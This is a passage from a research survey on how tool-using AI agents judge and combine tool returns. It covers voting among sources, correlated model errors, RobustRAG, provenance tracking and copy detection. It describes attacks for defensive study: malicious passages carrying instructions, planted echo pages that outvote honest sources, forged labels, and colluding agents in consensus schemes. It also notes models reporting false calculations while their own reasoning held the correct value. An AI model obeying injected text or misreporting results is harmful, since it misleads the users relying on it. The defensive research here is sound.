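Tool returns can share causes that are hard to see. Three search engines, for example, may have indexed the same mistaken page. The agent can also cause a shared failure by sending every tool the same bad question. If it asks three reliable databases where Arthur Lee died without saying it means the musician, all three may correctly report where the politician died.

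Similarly, taking the median reward from three verifiers could protect against one faulty verifier, but not against an error in an answer key that all three use.

### Sources that nobody can multiply

All the bounds compare f with a total n that the attacker can't change. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, since otherwise one traitor could pose as several loyal generals. To identify senders, they suggest connecting computers by fixed lines or using signatures.

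An agent connected to five named databases roughly satisfies this condition. One database may return false information, but it can't add more databases to the set. Web search is very different because new pages are very easy to publish. If three honest pages give one date and an attacker publishes eight paraphrases of another, a majority vote across pages selects the attacker's date. Reading more pages doesn't help if the attacker can publish more as well.

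The agent would therefore have to count independent sources and treat the eight paraphrases as one. To do that, it would need to know who published each page and where the claim came from, which may not be in the text.

### Answers that can be compared

A voting rule must be able to tell whether two answers agree. Lamport and colleagues note that two computers can get different times from the same working clock if they read it while it is advancing. Tool results have the same problem over much longer periods. A page that names Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany was correct while he held the office, and several such pages could outvote a current one. Before an agent counts votes, it needs to check that the answers refer to the same date and to the same person or thing.

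For numbers, the agent could treat each figure as an interval, as Marzullo does with sensor readings. Population figures of 387,000 and 390,000 for Iceland are compatible if each has a margin of two percent, and 930,000 isn't compatible with either. But most web pages don't give a margin, so someone has to choose one. Honest sources will seem to contradict each other if the margins are too narrow, and a false figure can seem to agree with true ones if they are too wide.

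Names and explanations are harder to compare. A simple program may count "W. R. Hearst" and "William Randolph Hearst" as different answers. A language model could recognise that they match, but its mistakes would then affect the vote. Two long research summaries may agree on some claims and disagree on others, so the agent would need to compare them claim by claim.

### An honest aggregator

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server combining the gradients is reliable, and suggest copying it across several machines if that assumption is too strong. In their model, a hostile worker can send any numbers but can't change the rule the server applies to them.

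In most agents, the language model that combines the answers reads them in the same prompt as its instructions. A tool return could therefore contain an instruction to ignore the other sources, as if a worker could reprogram the server. Even without such an instruction, a language model doesn't behave like a median. Confident wording can't change the median of three numbers, but it swayed the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested.

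An ordinary program outside the model could follow the theory more closely by querying a fixed set of sources, extracting one answer from each and applying the voting rule. It would have to collect all the answers before deciding, unlike GPT-5.4 in DRNoise, which often stopped searching after finding the planted review.

The agent would still have to use the program's result. Yang, Song and colleagues found that when Qwen models reported a false calculation, their own reasoning often contained the correct value.

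## Does asking several sources protect an agent?

A program that takes a vote among several sources still needs most of them to be right. In the earlier example of three sources, each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority was wrong at most 2.8 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and about 5.8 percent if half of each source's errors came from one shared cause. The first figure is an upper limit because two sources that give different wrong answers don't form a majority.

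The second figure has two parts. The shared cause affects 5 percent of questions and makes all three sources wrong. On the other 95 percent, each source errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053, and at least two err together 0.8 percent of the time. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

The correlation between two sources' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the sources always fail together. In this example, two sources are both wrong 5.26 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, so the correlation is (0.0526 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47. The average error of n such sources varies as much as that of

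n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. Three sources with a correlation of 0.47 are worth about 1.5 independent ones by this measure. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, adding sources never removes the variation that they share. However many there are, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, or about 2.1 here.

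This measure describes variation, not how often a vote is right. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for a large group of models. They assume that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold. The score combines the question's difficulty, which all the models share, with luck that is separate for each model. In a very large group the luck averages out, but the shared difficulty remains. If each model is right with probability α and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, even the best way of combining their answers is wrong with probability

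Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models that are right 90 percent of the time, this minimum is 3.5 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 7.6 percent at ρ = 0.8.

### How often do models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

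Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. The best models make few real errors, so a few questions with wrong keys could account for a large share of the errors counted against them.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and measured how often the models were wrong together. The next table shows the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for such judges. The three frontier judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed group combined them with three Gemini models and the five open-weight judges.

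| Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| 3 frontier | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| 11 mixed | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

The majority vote of the three frontier judges was wrong 6.7 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 8 percent average for a single judge. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong about 1.8 percent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

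The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was 0.07, so mixing them added a lot of independent information. The mixed group was still less accurate than the three frontier judges, because five of its members were much weaker. On a second set, where the frontier judges were only slightly better than the others, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent for the three frontier judges. A weaker but more independent source can improve a vote if it isn't too much weaker.

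A majority of weaker sources can also outvote a stronger one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 percent of the time. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

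Correlation explains only part of the gap between the vote and the best model, since the average model was right only 75 percent of the time. But fifteen independent models with that accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98 percent of the time, so shared errors clearly made the vote much less accurate. Some of the causes are easy to see. For example, only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.

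Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak support for that conclusion, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

### Voting on programs

Engineers tried a similar idea with software long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides which output to use. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that such programs often fail on the same inputs, partly because different teams misread a specification in the same way.

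Language models can write extra versions of a program with little effort. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. Average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or a vote passed every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

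They then divided this gain by the gain they would have expected from independent failures. A value of 1 means that voting achieved all of the expected gain.

| Programs in the vote | 3 programs | 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

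Using different models helped most, but voting still captured less than half of the expected gain. The calculation of that gain treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard. Programs also fail together when some tests are harder than others, so part of the shortfall may come from shared difficulty rather than shared mistakes, though both make voting less effective. No combination of models beat the best single one, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98.

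Programs can also share a mistake but fail different tests. On one problem about connected cells in a grid, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored how the cells were arranged. An agent that saw only their outputs could easily have mistaken them for independent attempts.

### Answering from each passage separately

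RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is the most direct use of robust voting for search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages found by a search. The model usually reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it treats the others. RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each passage separately, or say "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.

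For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. For short written answers, it extracts keywords from each response and counts how many responses contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough responses, then asks the model to answer from those keywords without seeing any passages. Counting keywords lets it match answers with different wording, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest".

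For some questions, the method guarantees that one malicious passage can't change the answer. Suppose nine honest passages give seven votes for Laika and two for Albert II as the first animal to orbit the Earth. An attacker who controls a tenth passage can give Albert II a third vote, but Laika still wins. The guarantee holds whatever the passage says and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows the question, the model's parameters and how the defence works.

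When one of ten passages was malicious, RobustRAG could guarantee a right answer, even in the worst case, on 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions. In one test with Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG answered 69 percent of questions correctly without an attack, but only 5 percent when a passage contained a malicious instruction and 16 percent when it contained a false claim. RobustRAG with keywords scored 71 percent without an attack and 72 percent under either attack. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

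Each figure comes from at most 100 questions and an old model, but the guarantee comes from counting, so it doesn't depend on the model's age. It requires knowing the right answer and which passages are trustworthy, so researchers can use it to measure the method's robustness on a test set, but an agent can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

RobustRAG largely solves the problem of an untrustworthy aggregator, since an instruction in one passage can't affect how the model reads another. It still needs a limit on the number of malicious passages, and its guarantee disappears when five of ten are malicious. Honest passages count only if they contain useful information. RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least a fifth of the responses that give an answer. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two responses, but if five or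 fewer do, a single malicious passage can get its keyword kept.

The research tasks in DRNoise would be especially hard for this method. No single true record contains the answer, so the model should say "I don't know" for each true record. Only the false review names a supplier directly, so that supplier could win with the only vote. Xiang and colleagues tested questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

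### Why copies win votes

Echoes undermine voting because each copy of a false claim counts as another vote. Reading each passage separately may even make the copying harder to notice. A model could spot that eight echoes repeat one another and cite no evidence only if it saw them together.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the search engine keeps most malicious pages out of the top results, but RobustRAG does nothing to ensure this. That assumption failed when Yang, Zeng and Li planted echoes.

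*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also has the model answer from each document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the method looks for a large set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. It gives priority to documents that rank higher in the search results. Its guarantees also depend on a limit on the number of corrupted documents. Eight pages that repeat the same claim don't contradict one another, so they form the kind of set the method looks for. The ranking helps only if the search engine puts the honest page higher, and someone who writes pages to answer a particular question may well get them ranked first.

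### Agents that judge one another

Other methods have agents assess the quality of answers instead of counting them. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) propose DecentLLMs, a system in which several worker agents answer a question and several evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system combines each answer's scores using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and returns the answer with the highest result. Like an ordinary median, the geometric median isn't affected much by a few extreme scores.

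The system allows for malicious agents that collude and lie, but assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. In one example with eight honest evaluators, it chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators and failed with seven. The attack was crude. Malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which made their answers easy to recognise. Malicious evaluators gave those answers full marks and all others zero.

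Honest evaluators also made mistakes. In the same example, one wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while a correct one received 55.6. The geometric median can limit the influence of a dishonest minority, but it can't correct a misconception that most honest evaluators share.

DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 test questions right, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of voting on a single agent's proposal. But Jo and Park simulated these alternatives by assuming that voters would accept the answers ranked about a third of the way and halfway down the evaluators' list. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the answers the evaluators ranked highest were better than those they ranked lower. Reaching agreement took about 221 seconds per question.

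*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Anchored Consensus that doesn't use separate evaluators. Each agent answers the question and exchanges answers with its neighbours in a network. It then scores its own answer and theirs, discards up to F neighbours whose answers scored lower than its own, and writes a new answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for several rounds. An earlier method relied on agents' self-reported confidence, so a malicious agent could gain influence just by claiming to be certain.

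The theory assumes that no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, and that the network stays connected after agents discard messages. Under these assumptions, every answer that an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent does the scoring itself, so the answers it keeps could all still be false.

In the strongest test, four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and three malicious agents worked on mathematics competition problems. At the start, the honest agents solved every problem. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 93 percent with the new method and 10 percent with the earlier one. But a majority vote on the initial answers would have been right every time, because four correct agents outnumber three wrong ones. Discussion with the new method was therefore slightly less accurate than a vote, and it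 used 91 model calls instead of seven.

The method can still help weaker agents. On another set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of small models rose from about 43 to 58 percent, and stronger models in the same group improved slightly. But the malicious agents in these experiments only repeated a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence, a trick the method is designed to ignore. A more serious attacker would write wrong answers that score well. Lee, Yun and colleagues didn't test that attack, or agents that use tools.

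### Asking the same source again

Repeating a query is the easiest way to get several answers, but it helps only when a tool's errors vary from call to call. Suppose one tool is wrong on a random 10 percent of calls, and another is always wrong on the same 10 percent of questions. Asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the first tool's error rate to at most 2.8 percent but leaves the second tool's at 10 percent. The research APIs that ignored misnamed filters made repeatable errors, like the second tool.

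Some of a language model's errors change when it is asked again, and others repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model gives in its usual response and repeats in all 15 random samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Comparing a model's repeated answers therefore catches a smaller share of its errors as models improve.

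A standard detector that looks for such disagreement scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, since self-consistent errors produce no disagreement to detect, but they show why consistency isn't evidence of truth.

A second model can help. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. This test differed from the ones that found high correlations between models, which may explain the low overlap. Its questions required written answers, which allow many different mistakes, and an error counted as shared only if Llama repeated it every time. Llama was also five times larger, so it may have known more of the answers.

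### Checks of a different kind

An agent can also test a return against a condition that any correct return must meet. Software engineers use this idea in *recovery blocks*, where a program checks a result with an acceptance test and runs another version of the code if the test fails. If a calculator gives 21 for (2 + 3) × 5, the agent can divide 21 by 5 and see that the result doesn't equal 2 + 3. If a database returns the same count with and without a filter, it probably didn't apply the filter.

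Such a check doesn't depend on most sources being reliable. If a source is wrong 10 percent of the time and a test catches 80 percent of its errors, only 2 percent of its returns are wrong and undetected, which is below the 2.8 percent limit for three independent sources. The agent still needs another way to find the answer when a return fails the test, and a poor test will also reject some correct returns.

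In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, three basic tests removed 40.8 percent of the programs, which raised the share of fully correct ones from 40 to 68 percent. Voting among five of the remaining programs then added only three points to average reliability. This comparison favours the tests because badly broken programs are easy to catch and because the tests came with correct outputs, which an agent often doesn't have.

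Asking another model whether an answer looks right is more like adding another vote than running a check of this kind. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers to grade other models overestimated the accuracy of weaker ones, because it counted shared errors as correct.

Recalculating with the same tool can also repeat a fault. The faulty code executor that Yang, Song and colleagues used changed every number in its output, so running the calculation again wouldn't have helped. Asking it for 2 + 2 would have exposed the problem. A question with a known answer is a good test for accidental faults like this, though not for attacks.

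Facts about the world are harder to check this way, but sometimes a known fact rules out a claim. No spacecraft reached orbit before 1957, so a monkey that flew in 1949 can't have been the first animal in orbit. Many false claims don't contradict anything so obvious. The planted claim that Tim Hanseroth wrote "The Story", for example, was plausible. To reject it, an agent would need to find out where the pages that make the claim got it.

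## Can a record of origin tell an agent what to believe?

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and what it passed through. Such a record might have shown the agent that the pages naming Tim Hanseroth were copies of one another, but it would not have shown which twin wrote "The Story".

Provenance can show who sent something, whether anyone has altered it since, and what it passed through on the way, but not whether the content is true. Suppose a thermometer attaches a digital signature to each reading. If it breaks and wrongly reports 40 degrees inside a refrigerator, the signature still proves that the reading came from that thermometer and that nobody changed it.

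A record of origin can help an agent that knows how reliable the source is. If the agent knows that a thermometer often fails, it can discount readings recorded as coming from that thermometer. But it has to learn about the failures from something other than the record.

### A wrong figure in three tool calls

Suppose the agent does the Iceland task in three calls. A web search returns the page with the wrong population of 930,000, and a government database returns the area. A code executor then divides the population by the area and returns 9.0.

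The simplest design labels each tool return. The harness marks the web page as untrusted and the other two returns as trusted. Each label is reasonable for its tool, but the final 9.0 counts as trusted even though one of the two numbers used to compute it came from the untrusted page.

*Trust propagation* avoids this by following the dependencies between returns. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks sources in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tools, trusted tools, the user, and the system's own instructions. Anything derived from several sources takes the lowest level among them. The 9.0 is then untrusted because the population figure is, and so is any later calculation that uses the 9.0.

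A third design, from *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), keeps a record that an auditor can check afterwards. It saves each claim the agent makes with the exact passage it cites, the version of the source and the sequence of tool calls. It also stores hashes, short codes computed from the saved text, so that any later change to the text produces a mismatch. For the Iceland task, the record would confirm that the page gave 930,000, the executor received that number and the agent reported 9.0. Repeating the division would give 9.0 again. An auditor could easily use the record to trace the mistake to the web page, but only if they already suspected one.

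Linking all these parts in one record helps detect when someone attaches a genuine citation from one run to a claim from another. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such substitutions, and their system detected 1,275. Checking the citation and the log of tool calls as separate records exposed only 18 percent of the substituted claims. Creating and checking a linked record took about two milliseconds.

Whether the cited passage supports the claim has to be checked separately. The simplest check in the study accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. It would accept "Iceland has 930,000 people" with a citation to a page that gives the number as 390,000. In one test, the system rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with, but this word check accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. A stricter check, which looks for contradictions, had a false acceptance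 rate of 7 percent on a separate set of 384 claims and passages. The design also assumes that the program making the record doesn't falsify it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on such records, makes the same distinction between what influenced a result and what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The survey also found that few systems are reported to protect their records against later changes.

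### The price of the minimum rule

Taking the lowest level of trust makes it hard to hide a bad source, but one web page can lower the trust of everything that follows. Because earlier tool returns stay in the prompt, whatever the model writes after reading a page depends, in the strictest sense, on that page. Suppose that one call in ten, at random, returns untrusted data. The probability that a run of ten calls includes at least one such return is

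1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and for 20 calls it is 0.88. A research agent that begins with a web search would have nothing trusted from the first step on, and its labels would no longer help it choose between sources.

More detailed tracking can slow the spread. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records a source for each value the agent passes to a tool, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. The request for Iceland's area doesn't use the population figure, so it would keep its trusted status. However, the agent itself reports these sources, and Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust its reports. Their system also aims to block unauthorised actions, such as sending an email the user didn't ask for, and doesn't cover an agent that gives the user a wrong answer.

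The minimum rule is also a poor guide to accuracy. If the population figure has a 90 percent chance of being right and the area a 95 percent chance, and their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, so the density deserves less trust than either input. If a second, independent web page gives the same population, the figure deserves more trust than either page alone justifies, but under the minimum rule it stays untrusted. The rule makes sense for deciding whether to allow a payment, where one bad input can do serious harm. An agent choosing between two population figures needs something closer to a probability.

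*Grading the Narrators* (2026) lets trust rise as well as fall by upgrading a weak chain of sources when an independent chain supports the same claim. The idea comes from the study of hadith, reports about the prophet Muhammad, in which scholars grade the people who passed each report on. In tests on two collections of texts, the rule upgraded all 603 weak chains in one and all 104 in the other. It also correctly upgraded none of the eight control cases, including one where the two chains shared an earlier source. But the chains were artificially weak, so these tests show that the rule works as designed, not that the claims it upgrades are more likely to be true.

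Any such rule needs a definition of independence. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each record in an agent's memory back to its original sources. Two records are independent only if each has at least one acceptable original source and they have none in common. Eight summaries of one web page therefore count once. This works when the agent's own system made the summaries, because the system can log each step. It works less well for eight separate web pages, because the system can log the downloads but not where the claim on each page came from. Eight copies of one press release would appear to be eight original sources.

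### Who could have written the label?

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways an agent can learn where a message came from. The message may include a label, such as "Source: Statistics Iceland". It may appear in a part of the conversation reserved for tool returns. Or the system may establish its origin outside the text. They prove that if the same text could have come from either of two senders, no reader can tell from the text alone which one sent it. An agent that gives extra trust to anything that looks like calculator output therefore gives the same trust to anyone who can imitate that output.

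A *message authentication code* lets the harness detect whether a tool's output was changed on the way, provided the two share a secret key. The tool uses the key to compute a short tag from its output and sends both. The harness computes the tag again and rejects the output if the tags differ. Someone who changes 390,000 to 930,000 on the way can't produce the matching tag without the key. The harness has to do this check outside the prompt, since an attacker could simply write "signature valid" in the text the agent reads. More generally, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a provenance record can itself be forged unless the system ties it to a lookup that the agent actually made.

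For a web search, though, the tag would prove only that the search tool returned the page, which already contained the transposed digit.

### What labels do to belief

Knowing where a return came from helps only if the agent acts on that knowledge. Yang, Song and colleagues also labeled their false search results and told the agents to take the labels into account. The table shows mean adoption rates for six models.

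| Label on the false results | Adoption rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9 |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3 |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7 |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5 |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2 |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0 |

The "Low" label reduced adoption by 5.1 points, with a drop in all six models. Part of that drop may come from the instruction to consider labels, which the agents without labels didn't receive. Comparing "Low" with "High" removes this difference and leaves a drop of 4.6 points. The name of the source hardly mattered, since the agents believed Reddit almost as often as Reuters. Even when the label put reliability at 0.10, they adopted the false answer more than 70 percent of the time.

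Simple advice worked about as well as the labels. When Yang, Song and colleagues told the same models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption fell to 70.0 percent, and accuracy didn't drop when the search results were correct. They tested the labels only on false results, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers a "Low" label would make an agent reject.

In a small experiment reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which colour code belonged to an item and allowed it to abstain. A tool returned the right code in 12 trials and a wrong one in 24. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of the 24 trials. When Bronder wrapped the return in extra information, including a field that marked it "unchecked" and two notes of caution, the model adopted the wrong code in 15, and its correct answers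 fell from 11 out of 12 to 3.

The warning seemed to make the model reject only true records, but this pattern is probably luck, or a preference for certain colour words, because nothing in the prompt distinguished true records from false ones. The total for both kinds of record is more informative. The model used the record in 25 of 36 trials without the warning and 18 of 36 with it, which suggests a moderate increase in caution but could also be chance. When Bronder repeated the no-warning trials four days later, the model adopted the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials, down from 14, for no known reason. In a separate run, the model had a reliable tool for checking the code, used it in all 144 trials and was right every time.

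Labels can also mark several reports as copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models by giving them news reports about invented people and asking whether the claims were true. The models had no prior knowledge of these people to rely on. Some prompts contained one report, and others contained three identical copies from different outlets. Some of the prompts with copies also included a note that all three were reprints of a single wire story, or a table that listed the same original source for each. The next table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

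| Model | One report | Three copies | Copies with note | Copies with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 42 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 1 |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three copies like one report, so the columns with provenance should match the first column. The two smaller models mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting 64 percent of claims from a single report but none from three copies labelled as one source. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may handle such notes better.

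### What a reliability label leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate label would not tell an agent how much to believe a particular claim, because sources make some errors more often than others. Suppose that a source is right with probability r, and that when the truth is y, a fraction ν of its errors give the answer v. According to Kawada and Kellis, an ideal reader who receives v should multiply the odds of v against y by

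r / ((1 − r)ν)

Suppose an agent remembers Iceland's population as 390,000, with odds of 100 to 1 over 930,000, and a page that is right 90 percent of the time gives 930,000. If the page's errors were spread evenly over 100 wrong figures, ν (the chance that an error gives this particular figure) would be 0.01, and the page's report would multiply the odds for 930,000 by a factor of 900. The odds would then favour the page by 9 to 1. If half of its errors were transposed digits, the page's reliability label would still be 0.90, but ν would be 0.5 and the factor only 18. The agent should then keep its own figure, at odds of more than 5 to 1.

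### Removing copies

A program can also use provenance to decide what the model sees. In the experiment with invented people, phi4 accepted 82 percent of false claims when it saw three reports with a note that they were copies, but only 21 percent when it saw just one of the reports.

The program first has to recognise the copies. *Evidence Laundering*, a 2026 study that Yang, Zeng and Li build on, found that deep research agents counted paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent support. It proposed a provenance gate that treats pages written to the same template as one source, and this reduced the effect. Such a gate did not help when Yang, Zeng and Li tried it on paraphrased copies that shared no template. With eight false copies in the collection, Qwen2.5-7B deferred to them on 59.4 percent of questions with the gate and 58.8 percent without it.

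TrustRAG, a filter that looks for clusters of similar passages, did better. It lowered deference to 22.8 percent with eight echoes but only to 41.7 percent with three, perhaps because a larger group of copies is easier to spot. Accuracy with eight echoes was still only 9.4 percent, because removing false pages doesn't retrieve the true one. Adding the filter to the trained EchoSpec agent, which searches further, raised accuracy to 19.0 percent and lowered deference to 12.8 percent.

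Metales and colleagues measured how well text comparison detects copied news. In a sample of 200,000 articles, it linked 18.9 percent to a near-copy from another outlet. It recognised 92 percent of reprints with light edits, but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The researchers therefore tried comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations instead of wording. The *novelty* of a later report is

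(items that don't appear in the earlier report) / (all items in the later report)

and the program treats the report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. A rewrite with ten such items, two of them new, scores 0.2. This test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports.

An attacker can raise a copy's novelty by inventing details. The test still caught 74 percent of rewrites when attackers did this, but it detected only 17 percent of 63 pairs of ordinary news articles that drew on the same source. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add facts of their own, which made the shared source harder to detect.

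Missed copies matter most when a program simply counts sources. Suppose it accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources, and an attacker publishes an original and ten copies. If the detector independently recognises each copy with probability 0.92, at least one passes as a separate source with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57, and this probability rises as the attacker publishes more copies.

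Combining copy removal with a model's judgment was more effective. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the lies, depending on the attack. With it, phi4 accepted 9 percent of lies spread by plain copies, 14 percent of those spread by rewrites, and 34 percent of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Removing copies also reduced the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. The method doesn't help when two outlets agree to publish the same lie but write their own reports.

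### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules are clearer about whether a model should obey tool outputs than about whether it should believe them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. This rule doesn't determine which factual claims in those outputs the model should accept.

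Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule about instructions and also covers what Claude should believe. Under its guidance, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. The constitution also provides that Claude should match its trust in an information channel to how secure the channel is.

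This is close to calibrated trust, but a stated aim isn't evidence of how a model behaves. In the test by Yang, Song and colleagues, the four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, adopted roughly half of the plausible false search results. Those results didn't look like they came from unreliable websites, so advice to be sceptical of such sites would have been hard to apply.

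### Shown provenance, or trained to use it?

Most of these experiments gave provenance information to models that had already been trained. Yang, Song and colleagues tested labels and further training separately, and neither Bronder nor Metales and colleagues trained models on provenance. The models may therefore have responded weakly to labels only because they had little training on labels that predicted anything.

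EchoSpec comes closer to training an agent to use provenance, because it rewards the agent for finding a primary source. But the agent isn't told who published a passage, so it would not have learned to use a provenance label if it saw one.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a check that could reward agents more directly for attending to origins. A language model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's answer, then traces each source's support for the main claim to its "evidence root". Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root, so they don't count as independent. A reward based on this check would favour agents that look for a second root. But the check relies on the documents' text, so it will probably miss a common source that none of them mentions.

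Training with labels could also keep an agent from losing the habit of checking. Suppose, as before, that a check repairs 60 percent of errors and carries a penalty of 0.02. During training, 95 percent of returns come from a tool that is right 98 percent of the time, and 5 percent from one that is right 80 percent of the time. Without labels, 2.9 percent of returns are wrong overall, so a check gains about 0.017, which is less than the penalty, and the agent learns to stop checking. If a label identifies the tool, a check on the weaker one gains 0.12, and the agent can learn to check only those returns. It would also learn to skip checks whenever it saw the better tool's label, so the harness would have to prevent anyone else from writing that label.

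## How can one tell whether an agent doubts too little or too much?

An agent that ignores every tool return will never adopt a false one, so it would score perfectly on a test containing only false returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in the experiment with invented people, where a note about copied reports led it to reject every claim, true or false. To tell good judgment from blanket suspicion, a test has to measure both how often the agent acts on false returns and how often it fails to use correct ones.

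### What doubt costs

Yang, Song and colleagues tested three additions to the agent's prompt. The first told agents to compare each return with what they already knew and with the constraints of the task. The second told them to verify conflicting returns with more tool calls, and the third told them to report conflicts to the user. The table shows accuracy when returns were correct and adoption of returns that were plausible but false, both in percent and averaged over six models.

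| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
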